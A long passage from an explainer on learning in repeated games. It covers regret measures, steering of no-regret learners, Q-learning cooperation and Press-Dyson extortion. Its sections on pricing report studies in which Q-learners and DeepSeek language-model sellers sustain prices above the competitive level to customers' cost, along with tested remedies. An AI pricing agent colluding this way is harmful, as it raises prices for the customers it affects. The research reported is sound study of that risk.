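Ofer Dekel and others later proved that an agent cannot improve on this slower rate if it sees only its own payoffs and its opponent can change the payoffs arbitrarily over time. Stronger assumptions allow faster learning. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) obtains policy regret that grows roughly like √n, even when the players see only part of the situation. This result requires that the opponent follow a fixed rule for responding to the agent's recent policies, and that small changes in those policies change the response only slightly.

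### Whether an agent can have both kinds of low regret

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret does not imply low external regret, although policy regret seems to be the more demanding measure. Against some opponents, any sequence of actions with low regret on one measure must have high regret on the other.

With the payoffs used here, an agent playing against tit-for-tat can't have both low external regret and low policy regret. To keep external regret low, it has to defect in nearly every round, which earns about 0.2 per round and leaves a policy regret of about 0.4 per round. Low policy regret requires an average payoff of about 0.6, so the agent has to cooperate often, and each cooperation adds at least 0.2 to its external regret.

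The 2018 paper illustrates the conflict with a different payoff rule. An agent gets 1/2 for repeating an action it has played in both of the last two rounds, 1 for switching away from it, and 0 whenever its last two actions differ. Always repeating the same action gives the highest possible long-run average, 1/2, but has an external regret of about n/2 over n rounds, because switching would have given 1 in each round considered separately. This example is less clear-cut than tit-for-tat, because an agent that cycles through A, A, B, B also averages 1/2 and has no external regret.

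The conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that are "stable", meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves hardly affects what the algorithm does next. Multiplicative weights is one example. A stable opponent would have responded very little to a different recent action, so it is nearly correct to treat its moves as fixed. The 2018 paper proves that two such players both have low policy regret.

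Even so, both agents learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Each has low policy regret only because the other would barely have reacted to a few rounds of cooperation. The theorem also covers only responses to the agent's last m actions, where m must be small compared with √n. If steady cooperation would win the partner over only after many more than m rounds, this version of policy regret does not count the loss from defecting.

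Low policy regret also does not determine which outcome the players reach. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that players with low policy regret can settle into any outcome available to players with low external regret, and into some others. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore possible under either measure.

### Partners with whom no algorithm can learn to cooperate

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. In the proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the opponent looks only at the agent's first action. If that action was wrong, the agent suffers the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. The agent can't know the right action in advance or correct a mistake. Its external regret is still zero, because every action gives the same loss from the second round on.

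Grim trigger creates the same difficulty, as Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. In their example, Alice has two actions and both players want the same outcome. With one possible partner, she gets 2 per round as long as she always plays the first action. With another, she gets 2 as long as she always plays the second. If she ever plays the other action, either partner switches permanently to an action that gives a payoff of 1. Alice has to guess on her first move, and the best expected average she can guarantee is 1.5, although the right action would have earned 2.

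De Farias and Megiddo avoid such cases by assuming that the opponent is "flexible", which means that an expert's average payoff must settle at the same value, and at the same speed, whatever happened earlier. Loftin and Oliehoek object that many ordinary learners violate the second requirement. Suppose Bob chooses the best reply to the average of all Alice's past moves, a rule known as fictitious play. If Alice has played one action 1,000 times, she must play the other more than 1,000 times before Bob follows her. After a shorter trial, she might wrongly conclude that Bob will never cooperate on the new action.

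Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider partners who forgive any mistake eventually but may take longer and longer to do so. They prove that no algorithm can always do as well against such partners as the best fixed action. The proof uses a game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. With ten actions, it works as follows:

- If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he matches her only if she plays one particular action, which he picked because she was unlikely to settle on it. She averages about 0.1, when that action would have earned her 1.
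- If Alice never stops experimenting, Bob works out how long she is likely to keep her current action and plays at random until she has probably moved on. He would have matched any action that she kept for good, but she never finds out and again averages about 0.1.

Combining the two strategies gives a partner against whom any algorithm falls short by at least about 0.32 per round, even one that chooses at random whether to settle.

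This is a worst-case result, and Bob has to know Alice's algorithm in detail to behave this way. For some algorithms, no computer program could carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed against every computable forgiving partner. They suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they have a reason to, for example because adapting is a best reply to what they believe about Alice. A partner who wants to coordinate would then have little reason to behave like Bob.

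### Limits on memory and on changes of strategy

Liu and colleagues compare the agent with a wider range of alternatives than a single fixed action, so they need further restrictions. They prove that three of these restrictions are necessary.

One restriction is that the alternative strategy can change only slowly over time. Suppose the agent has to guess coin tosses that an opponent controls, and the opponent always picks the side the agent is less likely to guess. The agent will be wrong at least half the time on average. Without this restriction, the alternative strategy could guess every toss correctly, so the agent's regret would grow by at least 0.5 per round on average, however it played.

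The alternative also must not remember the entire history perfectly. If it did, a single unchanging strategy could count the rounds and prescribe the correct guess for each one, which would avoid the first restriction.

The third restriction is on the opponent's memory, and limiting its length isn't enough. A grim-trigger player, for example, needs to remember only the previous round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in that round and otherwise defects, so its own defections keep the punishment going forever. Liu and colleagues use a similar opponent in their proof, one that responds once to the agent's first move and then repeats its own last action for the rest of the game.

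To rule out such behaviour, they assume that the influence of older rounds fades exponentially. If two histories have the same last L rounds, the opponent's probability of choosing any given action may differ between them by at most a factor of 1 − λ^(L+1), where λ is below 1. This assumption excludes ordinary tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 0 after one defection, even though it is the partner in the example that motivates the new measure.

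Liu and colleagues give two methods that avoid an intractable optimisation. The simpler one minimises a local version of their regret, in which the strategy is changed in only one round at a time. In a two-player game its guarantee requires λ to be at most 1/8, which means the opponent's probability of cooperating can vary by no more than about 7 percentage points between any two histories. With the payoffs above, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff in the current round by at least 0.2 and could raise its expected payoff in the next round by only about 0.05. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover opponents who reciprocate strongly enough for the next round's gain to outweigh that loss.

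The other method can handle a tit-for-tat partner who sometimes makes random moves. It requires every player to keep some minimum probability of choosing each action, and opponents to change their strategies slowly.

Liu and colleagues also tested the simpler method in a stag hunt, where two players get 1.0 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. The method led the players to hunt the stag together more often. But this is an easier test than sustaining cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because hunting the stag is the best reply to a partner who does so, even in a single round.

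### How a planner can exploit a no-regret learner

An opponent who knows how a no-regret algorithm works can steer it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a planner who wants the highest total over the whole game and faces a learner with low external regret. They give an example with the following payoffs, where the planner chooses the row and the planner's payoff comes first (the learner's 0.01 stands for any small positive number):

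| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Bottom prefers Middle. Suppose first that the planner announces fixed probabilities for the two rows and the learner chooses the best reply. If Bottom is more likely than Top, the learner plays Middle and the planner gets −2. Otherwise no column gives the planner more than 0 on average. The most a planner can get by committing in advance is called the Stackelberg value of the game, which here is 0.

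A planner who exploits the learning process can do much better. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far, starting with Left. The planner plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50. After the first 50 rounds, Left would have earned the learner 0.5, Right 0 and Middle −50. One round of Bottom pushes Left's total below zero. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 49 rounds, because Middle takes the whole second half to make up its deficit. The planner earns 49 × 2 = 98.

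The learner's external regret is only 0.5, because it earns −0.5 in total and the best fixed action would have earned 0. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan earns the planner about 1 per round against any "mean-based" learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Multiplicative weights and many other common no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

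A learner can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret measures, for each action the learner played, how much more another action would have earned in the same rounds. In the example, Middle would have earned 49 more in the rounds in which the learner played Right, so swap regret is high. Deng and colleagues show that a planner can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions.

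In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner therefore can't get more than about 0.2 per round from a no-regret learner, which defects almost regardless of what the planner does. Low swap regret protects the learner against this kind of steering, but it doesn't help the two cooperate, because it also takes the opponent's moves as given and so ignores whether a partner would reciprocate.

Steering is also much less profitable when one player's gain is the other's loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, describe a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper who learns from past kicks. The goalkeeper's low regret limits the kicker's extra gain, because any such gain is a loss for the goalkeeper. The kicker can still profit from the goalkeeper's delay in adjusting, but the total gain over n kicks typically grows like √n, on the order of 100 goals in 10,000 kicks. Under suitable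 conditions, random errors in the goalkeeper's information don't prevent this gain.

In other games, finding the best way to steer a learner can be very hard. In another 2026 paper, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider planners who know a mean-based learner's exact rule. They prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan in every game. This offers learners only limited protection, because a planner can profit without the best plan. The two-phase plan above takes almost no calculation, and opponent-shaping methods search for similar ways to influence a partner that is still learning.

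## Algorithms that learn from their own rewards

The usual form of multiplicative weights requires the reward that every action would have earned in each round. Many agents observe only the action they took and the reward that followed. Q-learning, a well-known reinforcement learning method, can learn from this information alone, and it can also credit an action with rewards from later rounds.

### How Q-learning works

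A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number for every combination of a state s and an action a. In a repeated game, the state usually consists of the players' latest moves. The number, written Q(s, a), estimates the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each round has four steps:

- The agent looks up the current state in its table.
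- With probability 1 − ε, it takes the action with the highest value. Otherwise it explores, which means that it picks an action at random.
- It receives a reward r and observes the next state, s′.
- It updates the value of the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest value in state s′]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest result counts compared with earlier experience. All other values in the table stay the same.

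The discount factor γ appears only in the last term, where it weights the best value available in the next state. At γ = 0 that term vanishes, and Q(s, a) becomes a running average of the immediate rewards from action a in state s, with less weight on older rewards.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 and α = 0.1 meets a tit-for-tat partner, and all its values start at 0. It defects on the cooperating partner and receives 5, so the value of defecting rises to 0.5. This value doesn't yet reflect the partner's retaliation, which lowers it only after the agent has learned that it earns less when the partner is about to defect. With enough experience, the values approach 15 for cooperating with a cooperative partner and 14.6 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. With γ = 0, they approach 3 and 5, so the agent defects.

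If the partner follows a fixed rule, Q-learning finds the best policy under fairly general conditions, including trying every action in every state often enough. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain why there is no such guarantee when the partner learns too. The rewards for an action then change with the partner's policy, so the agent's estimates from past rewards can become outdated. A Q-learner is naive in that it does not anticipate how its moves will affect what the partner learns.

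### When two learners can keep cooperating

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out which pairs of policies are stable when two Q-learners play a repeated donation game. Each learner sees both players' previous moves, so there are four states. A pair is stable if learning restores it after a small disturbance to their Q-values. This requires the prescribed action to be strictly better than the alternative in every state when the partner uses the same policy.

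When exploration is rare, the conditions are:

| Policy of both learners | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Always defect | always |
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Tit-for-tat | never |
| Always cooperate | never |

The condition for grim trigger is the threshold derived earlier for two players who do not learn. With win-stay, lose-shift, a learner who defects saves c at once. The two moves then differ, so both players defect in the next round and the learner gets 0 instead of b − c. Both cooperate again in the round after that. The discounted loss is γ(b − c), and cooperation is stable if this exceeds c. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for the discount factor is 0.2 for grim trigger and 0.25 for win-stay, lose-shift. If b is 2c or less, win-stay, lose-shift cannot be stable at any discount factor below 1.

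Tit-for-tat is never stable, although it is a best reply to itself when γ is above c/b. Learners sometimes defect while exploring, so they find out what retaliation earns. As shown earlier, a player patient enough to keep cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner also does better by not retaliating. When γ is above c/b, the learner therefore ends up cooperating unconditionally, which the partner can exploit. When γ is below c/b, the learner ends up defecting in every state.

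Grim trigger has a different weakness, which affects very patient learners. After a defection, both players defect until they happen to cooperate in the same round, and the partner cooperates only when it explores, with probability ε/2. A learner can give up c to cooperate in case the partner does too. With b = 5, c = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it gives up 1 for an expected gain of only 0.17. At γ = 0.999, the expected gain rises to 3.3 because future cooperation counts for much more, so the learner prefers cooperating to punishing and no longer plays grim trigger. In this example, grim trigger is stable only when γ is between about 0.20 and 0.985. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids the problem because its punishment lasts one round.

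Cooperation can last under these conditions, but learners may not reach it, because constant defection is also stable. Geng and colleagues ran simulations with γ = 0.999 in which the learners initially preferred to defect in every state but still switched to win-stay, lose-shift. The learners updated their values from batches of 64 rounds, and random variation between batches could lead them to stop defecting.

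Geng and colleagues also let agents learn to choose among whole strategies, judging each one by its long-run average payoff against the current population. These agents moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat, which was again only a temporary stage, and then to generous tit-for-tat. They then cycled among three strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

### Cooperation caused by poor exploration

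Q-learners can also cooperate when reciprocity is impossible. Suppose that two learners play the donation game without any record of past moves, so that each has just one value for cooperating and one for defecting. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. Yet Geng and colleagues find that two identical learners can keep cooperating most of the time if exploration is below

1 − √(c/b)

The formula does not contain γ, so this can happen even at γ = 0.

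This happens because the learners rarely update the value of an action they are not currently choosing. While both cooperate, the value of cooperating approaches b − c, and neither learns much about defecting. If defecting comes to have the higher value, both switch to it, earn nothing from each other, and quickly lower its value again. The value of cooperating hardly changes in the meantime, so both soon return to cooperation. Each learner in effect compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, when it should compare cooperating and defecting against the same partner.

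With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit on exploration is about 0.29. In the lasting pattern, cooperation has the higher value 94% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 83% at ε = 0.2. Above the limit, the learners explore enough to discover that defection has the higher payoff, and only mutual defection remains. The starting values also matter. With γ = 0 and very rare exploration, the learners end up cooperating if they initially value cooperation above 0, the payoff from mutual defection.

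Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, studies learners without memory whose update rule has no discount factor. When they rarely experiment, the learning rate α and the payoffs determine whether they cooperate or defect in the long run. Suppose that, with the standard payoffs, a learner values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1. If it defects once and receives 5, the value of defecting rises to 1 + 4α. This is still below 3 if α is less than 1/2, so a slow learner goes back to cooperating even after a very profitable defection.

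*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that varied the learning rate and the discount factor. Cooperation was highest when learners gave weight to both past experience and the future. Short-sighted learners also cooperated at a moderate level if their learning rate was low enough to preserve past experience.

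### How to tell it from reciprocity

More than one process can produce a high cooperation rate. The most direct way to distinguish them is to hold the partner's policy fixed and calculate the agent's best reply. If cooperation rests on reciprocity, defecting lowers the agent's discounted total payoff. In the game without memory, defecting raises its payoff by c in every round, so an agent that cooperates is making a mistake.

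Another test is to retrain the agents without information about past moves. This makes reciprocity impossible, but cooperation caused by poor exploration can persist. Retraining with a discount factor below the relevant threshold serves the same purpose.

Increasing exploration is a less reliable test because it also disrupts reciprocity. With b = 5 and c = 1, the mistaken cooperation disappears once the exploration rate ε is above 0.55, while win-stay, lose-shift stops being stable at about 0.44, even for extremely patient learners. If cooperation breaks down as exploration increases, either process could therefore have produced the cooperation.

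### Q-learners that set prices

Competing sellers, such as the two petrol stations described at the start, face a similar dilemma, but their cooperation harms customers. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can gain in a single round by changing its price while the other keeps its price the same.

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level, and remembered both sellers' previous prices. This gave each learner 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. The learners chose prices at random at first, then gradually stopped exploring. Each session continued until neither learner's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took about 850,000 rounds with medium settings.

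Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (monopoly). Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, average profit was between 70% and 90%. With the settings they examined most closely, it was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four. The learners were not programmed to collude and could communicate only through their prices.

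To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both sellers follow their learned policies. The other seller responded by cutting its price too, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller lowered its price by about 13%, to 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3–4% on average. Calvano and colleagues never saw grim trigger, in which a single cut is punished permanently. They point out that when sellers experiment, such punishment would soon trap both in a price war.

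They also varied the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.95, the value in their main experiments, profits were more than 80% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This figure declined smoothly as γ fell, reaching 16% at γ = 0.35. Even 16% may overstate the effect of learning, because the sellers could not charge the exact competitive price, and charging the nearest price above it would already give about 12%.

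As γ fell below 0.35, profits rose slightly, although theory predicts they should keep falling. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is because γ also affects how fast the algorithm learns. When values settle, the latest reward has a weight of about α(1 − γ) relative to the information already in the table. A lower γ therefore makes the learner react more strongly to recent results, which can disrupt learning when the rival is still exploring. For the same reason, an experiment that changes only γ does not measure the effect of foresight alone.

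### Whether the price cuts are punishments

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and found the same response to a forced price cut. A one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs. They then stopped the learning and tested the fixed policies in other ways.

When one seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a price cut. A rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices could also produce this response, so the result does not settle whether the rival was responding to cheating. But in 89% of the pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices from all 225 states. A return to high prices after a forced cut is therefore weak evidence of a response to cheating.

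They also paired sellers from different training runs, and the strategies each seller had learned with one partner did not carry over to others. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. When the trained sellers met a grim-trigger opponent that began with a high price, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds and set off permanent retaliation.

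The strongest evidence against deterrence is that switching to the best reply to its partner's fixed policy would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, even after accounting for every later reaction. Both sellers were already playing a best reply in only one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because the sellers never try the profitable deviations.

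This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which both sellers played best responses in about half of the sessions and lost only 0.2% on average by not playing them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation considered only a change to a single price, after which the seller returned to its learned policy. If so, both figures can be correct. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as a best response to the rival's learned strategy, which suggests a broader comparison. Differences in training explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the possible gain fell to 10.4%.

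The rival's response therefore makes the simplest undercutting unprofitable, but a better-planned deviation can still increase profits. Even so, the fall in profits at low discount factors is good evidence that foresight contributed to the high prices in this market.

### High prices without foresight

Other learners reach high prices without valuing the future at all. Calvano and colleagues cite a study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learners in a quantity-setting market restricted output and so raised prices. Learners that were short-sighted and had no memory restricted output even more. Calvano and colleagues think these learners probably failed to learn the best strategy, because such sellers cannot reward or punish one another.

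John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied how the update rule affects short-sighted sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount that prices fell to the competitive level when the algorithms also updated the values of prices they had not charged, using the profit each would have earned. The same comparison protects customers here but prevents useful cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where it makes a no-regret algorithm defect. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the price it charged, so it can keep undervaluing a profitable price cut.

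Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe how such errors can keep two sellers' prices high. Because each seller's profit depends on both prices, the sellers' estimates rise and fall together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that this mechanism requires no threat and no memory of past prices. Compte writes in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (2023) that Banchio and Mantegazza's learners never stop exploring, and that they cannot return to cooperation if their starting values are unfavourable enough.

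This may explain why Calvano and colleagues found only modest profit gains among sellers without memory. Their learners began by choosing entirely at random. In the donation game, only mutual defection is stable at such a high rate of exploration, and learners that have settled on it can keep defecting as exploration slowly declines.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reply that the algorithms of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes explore mechanically, while theirs explore at random. They argue that random exploration leads to genuine collusion even when sellers update only their value estimates for the prices they charged. High prices could still arise without foresight, but their reply gives reason not to assume that every Q-learner reaches them that way.

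Later work also links high prices to limited exploration. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices become permanent when experimentation ends, because the sellers can no longer discover a better price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites experiments in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. It also notes that there is little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning, so the algorithm's weaknesses may not be typical of commercial software.

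The problem also arises outside Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines sellers that repeatedly estimate demand and then choose the price that seems most profitable. These sellers can charge too much without any punishment strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe one way this can happen. A seller that leaves its competitors out of the estimate may underestimate how sensitive customers are to its price.

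### Language models as sellers

A language model can choose prices by reasoning from a written description of the market, without being trained on it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of an open-weight DeepSeek model compete under demand conditions similar to those of the 2020 experiments. Each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own results, but not the demand formula. The prompt told it to maximise discounted profit and gave a discount factor.

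| Discount factors in the prompts | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One 0, the other 0.95 | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both 0.95 | $1.80 | 22% |

Each average comes from ten runs. Setting γ to 0 for both sellers prevented high prices in this experiment. But as in the earlier experiments with prompts, this shows only that the model could follow a short-sighted instruction.

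In the mixed pair, instructing only one seller to be short-sighted did not bring prices down to the competitive level. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. A short-sighted seller should charge more than the competitive price when its rival's price is high, and under the demand formula the best reply to $1.65 is about $1.55. The patient rival therefore accounts for much of the short-sighted seller's high price. The remaining five cents may be a small error, since they reduced its profit by less than 1%.

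Other differences between sellers also lowered prices. When only one seller could see its rival's past prices, prices averaged 7% above the competitive level. A patient language model competing with a Q-learner failed to establish stable high prices within 1,000 rounds. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference, however, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one's price.

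In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested remedies that do not change the discount factor. With DeepSeek-V3.1, one of two prompts led to significantly higher prices than the other. A written warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging sellers for the damages they could expect to pay for collusion brought prices close to that level, and adding an active competitor that set prices at random had the strongest effect.

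### Whether setting γ to 0 prevents collusion

Whether a discount factor (γ) of 0 prevents collusion depends partly on how collusion is defined. Many economists use the word only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing one another. A seller with γ = 0 that has correctly learned its immediate profits has no reason to take part in such a scheme, because it ignores later punishment. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any prices above the competitive level. Setting γ to 0 does not reliably prevent such prices, since sellers may never discover that a lower price would immediately earn more.

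Whether Q-learners price competitively also depends on how well they evaluate the prices they are not charging. They can do this better by exploring more, or by updating the values of all prices if they have enough information to calculate what each would have earned. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes algorithms that have too little memory to make threats. These algorithms avoid high prices at full computational capacity, but can reach them when their ability to explore is limited.

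Firms may not choose algorithm settings that keep prices low. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) models two players who each choose how much their Q-learner explores before the algorithms play the same one-shot game repeatedly. In every equilibrium, both players earn more than they would by playing the one-shot equilibrium. In simulations, the players tended to choose more exploration than would maximise their joint payoff, but not enough to restore competition.

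Compte lets each player add a fixed bonus to the value of certain actions, such as cooperation, and keep the bonus that earns the most in the long run. The bonus can benefit players by helping their algorithms avoid long periods of mutual defection. The same approach produces high prices in a market like the one in the 2020 experiments, even though the algorithms have no memory of past prices. A firm can therefore select an algorithm for its long-run profit even if the algorithm itself ignores future payoffs. A rule requiring γ = 0 would not prevent this, so a regulator would also have to test what prices the algorithms reach together.

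## Agents that change what their partners learn

An agent can value every round of a game and still overlook what its partner will learn from it. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, and both players are patient. The agent earns 3 per round whether it also plays tit-for-tat or cooperates unconditionally. But if the agent cooperates unconditionally, the partner can raise its own payoff from 3 to 5 per round by switching to defection when it next revises its strategy, which leaves the agent with 0. The partner would not gain in the long run by defecting against tit-for-tat. Q-learners that drift from tit-for-tat into unconditional cooperation face this problem.

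There are therefore two time scales. Within a game, rounds follow one another while the strategies stay fixed. From one game to the next, learning changes the strategies. Let J₁ be the agent's total payoff in the first game, J₂ its total after the partner has revised its strategy once, and so on. A naive learner tries to increase its payoff against the partner's present strategy. A learning-aware agent tries to increase

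J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + …

and may accept a lower J₁ if that changes the partner's strategy in its favour.

### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how strongly one fixed strategy can influence a partner that learns. In their main example, a player (the extortioner) looks only at the previous round:

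| Previous round | Extortioner cooperates with probability |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In a very long game with the standard payoffs, this strategy ties the two average payoffs together whatever the partner does:

extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)

Mutual defection pays 1, so the extortioner gets three quarters of everything the two players earn above that level.

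Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but counting the extortioner's switches gives the same result. In the long run, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. Let u be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, v the share in which only the extortioner does, and w the share in which only the partner does. With the probabilities in the table, this means (2/13)u + (1/2)v = (7/26)w, which simplifies to 4u + 13v = 7w.

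The quantity (extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) is 2 − 6 = −4 in a round of mutual cooperation, −1 − 12 = −13 if only the extortioner cooperates, 4 + 3 = 7 if only the partner cooperates, and 0 if both defect. Its average over all rounds is −4u − 13v + 7w, which is zero by the accounting rule.

The partner can still choose how much there is to divide:

| Partner's strategy | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
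|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extortioner can choose a factor other than 3. As the factor rises, the extortioner's highest possible payoff approaches 4.33, but the partner's approaches 1, leaving the partner no reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces it. A longer memory does not help the partner escape. Press and Dyson prove that, against a player who remembers only one round, any long-memory strategy gives the same average payoffs as some one-round-memory strategy.

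Related strategies let a player fix its partner's average payoff at any value between 1 and 3, though no player can fix its own payoff this way. By switching slowly among these strategies, a player could reward a learning partner for almost any behaviour.

### Why a partner gives in or refuses

If a partner that always defects against this extortioner tries cooperating once, it loses 1 in that round. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/26. If it does, its cooperation lasts two rounds on average while the partner defects, and each of those rounds gives the partner 4 more than mutual defection. The partner's expected net gain is 4 × 7/13 − 1, or about 1.15, and the extortioner gains three times as much. A partner that keeps any change that raises its own payoff will therefore start to cooperate. In Press and Dyson's simulations with an extortion factor of 5, partners that improved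 in small steps always reached the highest payoff available to them, 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94.

A partner who understands that the extortioner might change its strategy faces a different choice, which Press and Dyson compare to an ultimatum. The partner can accept 1.91 per round, or refuse to cooperate and leave both players with 1. Refusing lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so an extortioner who notices may lower the demand. If the extortioner never reconsiders, refusing leaves the partner worse off.

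People often refuse to cooperate with an extortionate partner, even when cooperating would earn them more. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which participants unknowingly played against a computer program. Some programs used an extortionate strategy and others a generous one, but participants earned the most against both by cooperating fully. Participants cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three, the rate had risen to 85% against the strongly generous program but only to 33% against the strongly extortionate one.

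The difference disappears when people know beforehand that they are playing against a computer. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where participants knew this and played long enough to learn, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. McAvoy and colleagues interpret refusal as a concern for fairness, but participants may also have hoped that a human partner would relent. Knowing that the partner is a program removes both reasons, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them.

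### How far extortion can be resisted

A partner that learns selfishly does not always find its best reply. Chen and Zinger proved that when T + S lies between 2P and 2R, as it does with the standard payoffs, every path of small improvements against an extortioner leads to full cooperation. Building on this proof, Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, found that outside that range selfish learners often stop at a strategy that no small change can improve, although a very different one would give them a higher payoff. Learners can get stuck even within the range if the fixed player's strategy does not enforce a relation between the two players' payoffs. Random noise in the learning or the moves makes learners less likely to get stuck.

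A partner can also fix its own strategy and leave the extortioner to adjust. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, look for "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns most by offering a fair split. Generous strategies of the same mathematical family are one example. Suppose the partner always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates with probability 0.3 if only it cooperated, 0.8 if only the extortioner did, and 0.2 if both defected. By the same accounting as before, the partner's payoff falls short of 3 by exactly twice as much as the extortioner's does. The two players' rules together determine both payoffs:

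| Extortion factor | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

An extortioner who wants the highest payoff will lower the factor to 1. But while the factor stays at 3, a partner that resists gets 1.40 instead of the 1.91 it would get by giving in. Resisting therefore helps the partner only if the extortioner eventually adapts, and each player does better if the other adapts first.

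Chen and Fu also list win-stay, lose-shift as unbending. With the standard payoffs, an extortioner facing this strategy averages at most 2.67, while a player who opens with cooperation and plays fairly gets 3. But the extortioner's average rises from about 2 when its extortion factor is just above 1 to 2.36 when the factor is 3, so if it adjusts the factor in small steps, it will raise its demand instead of lowering it.

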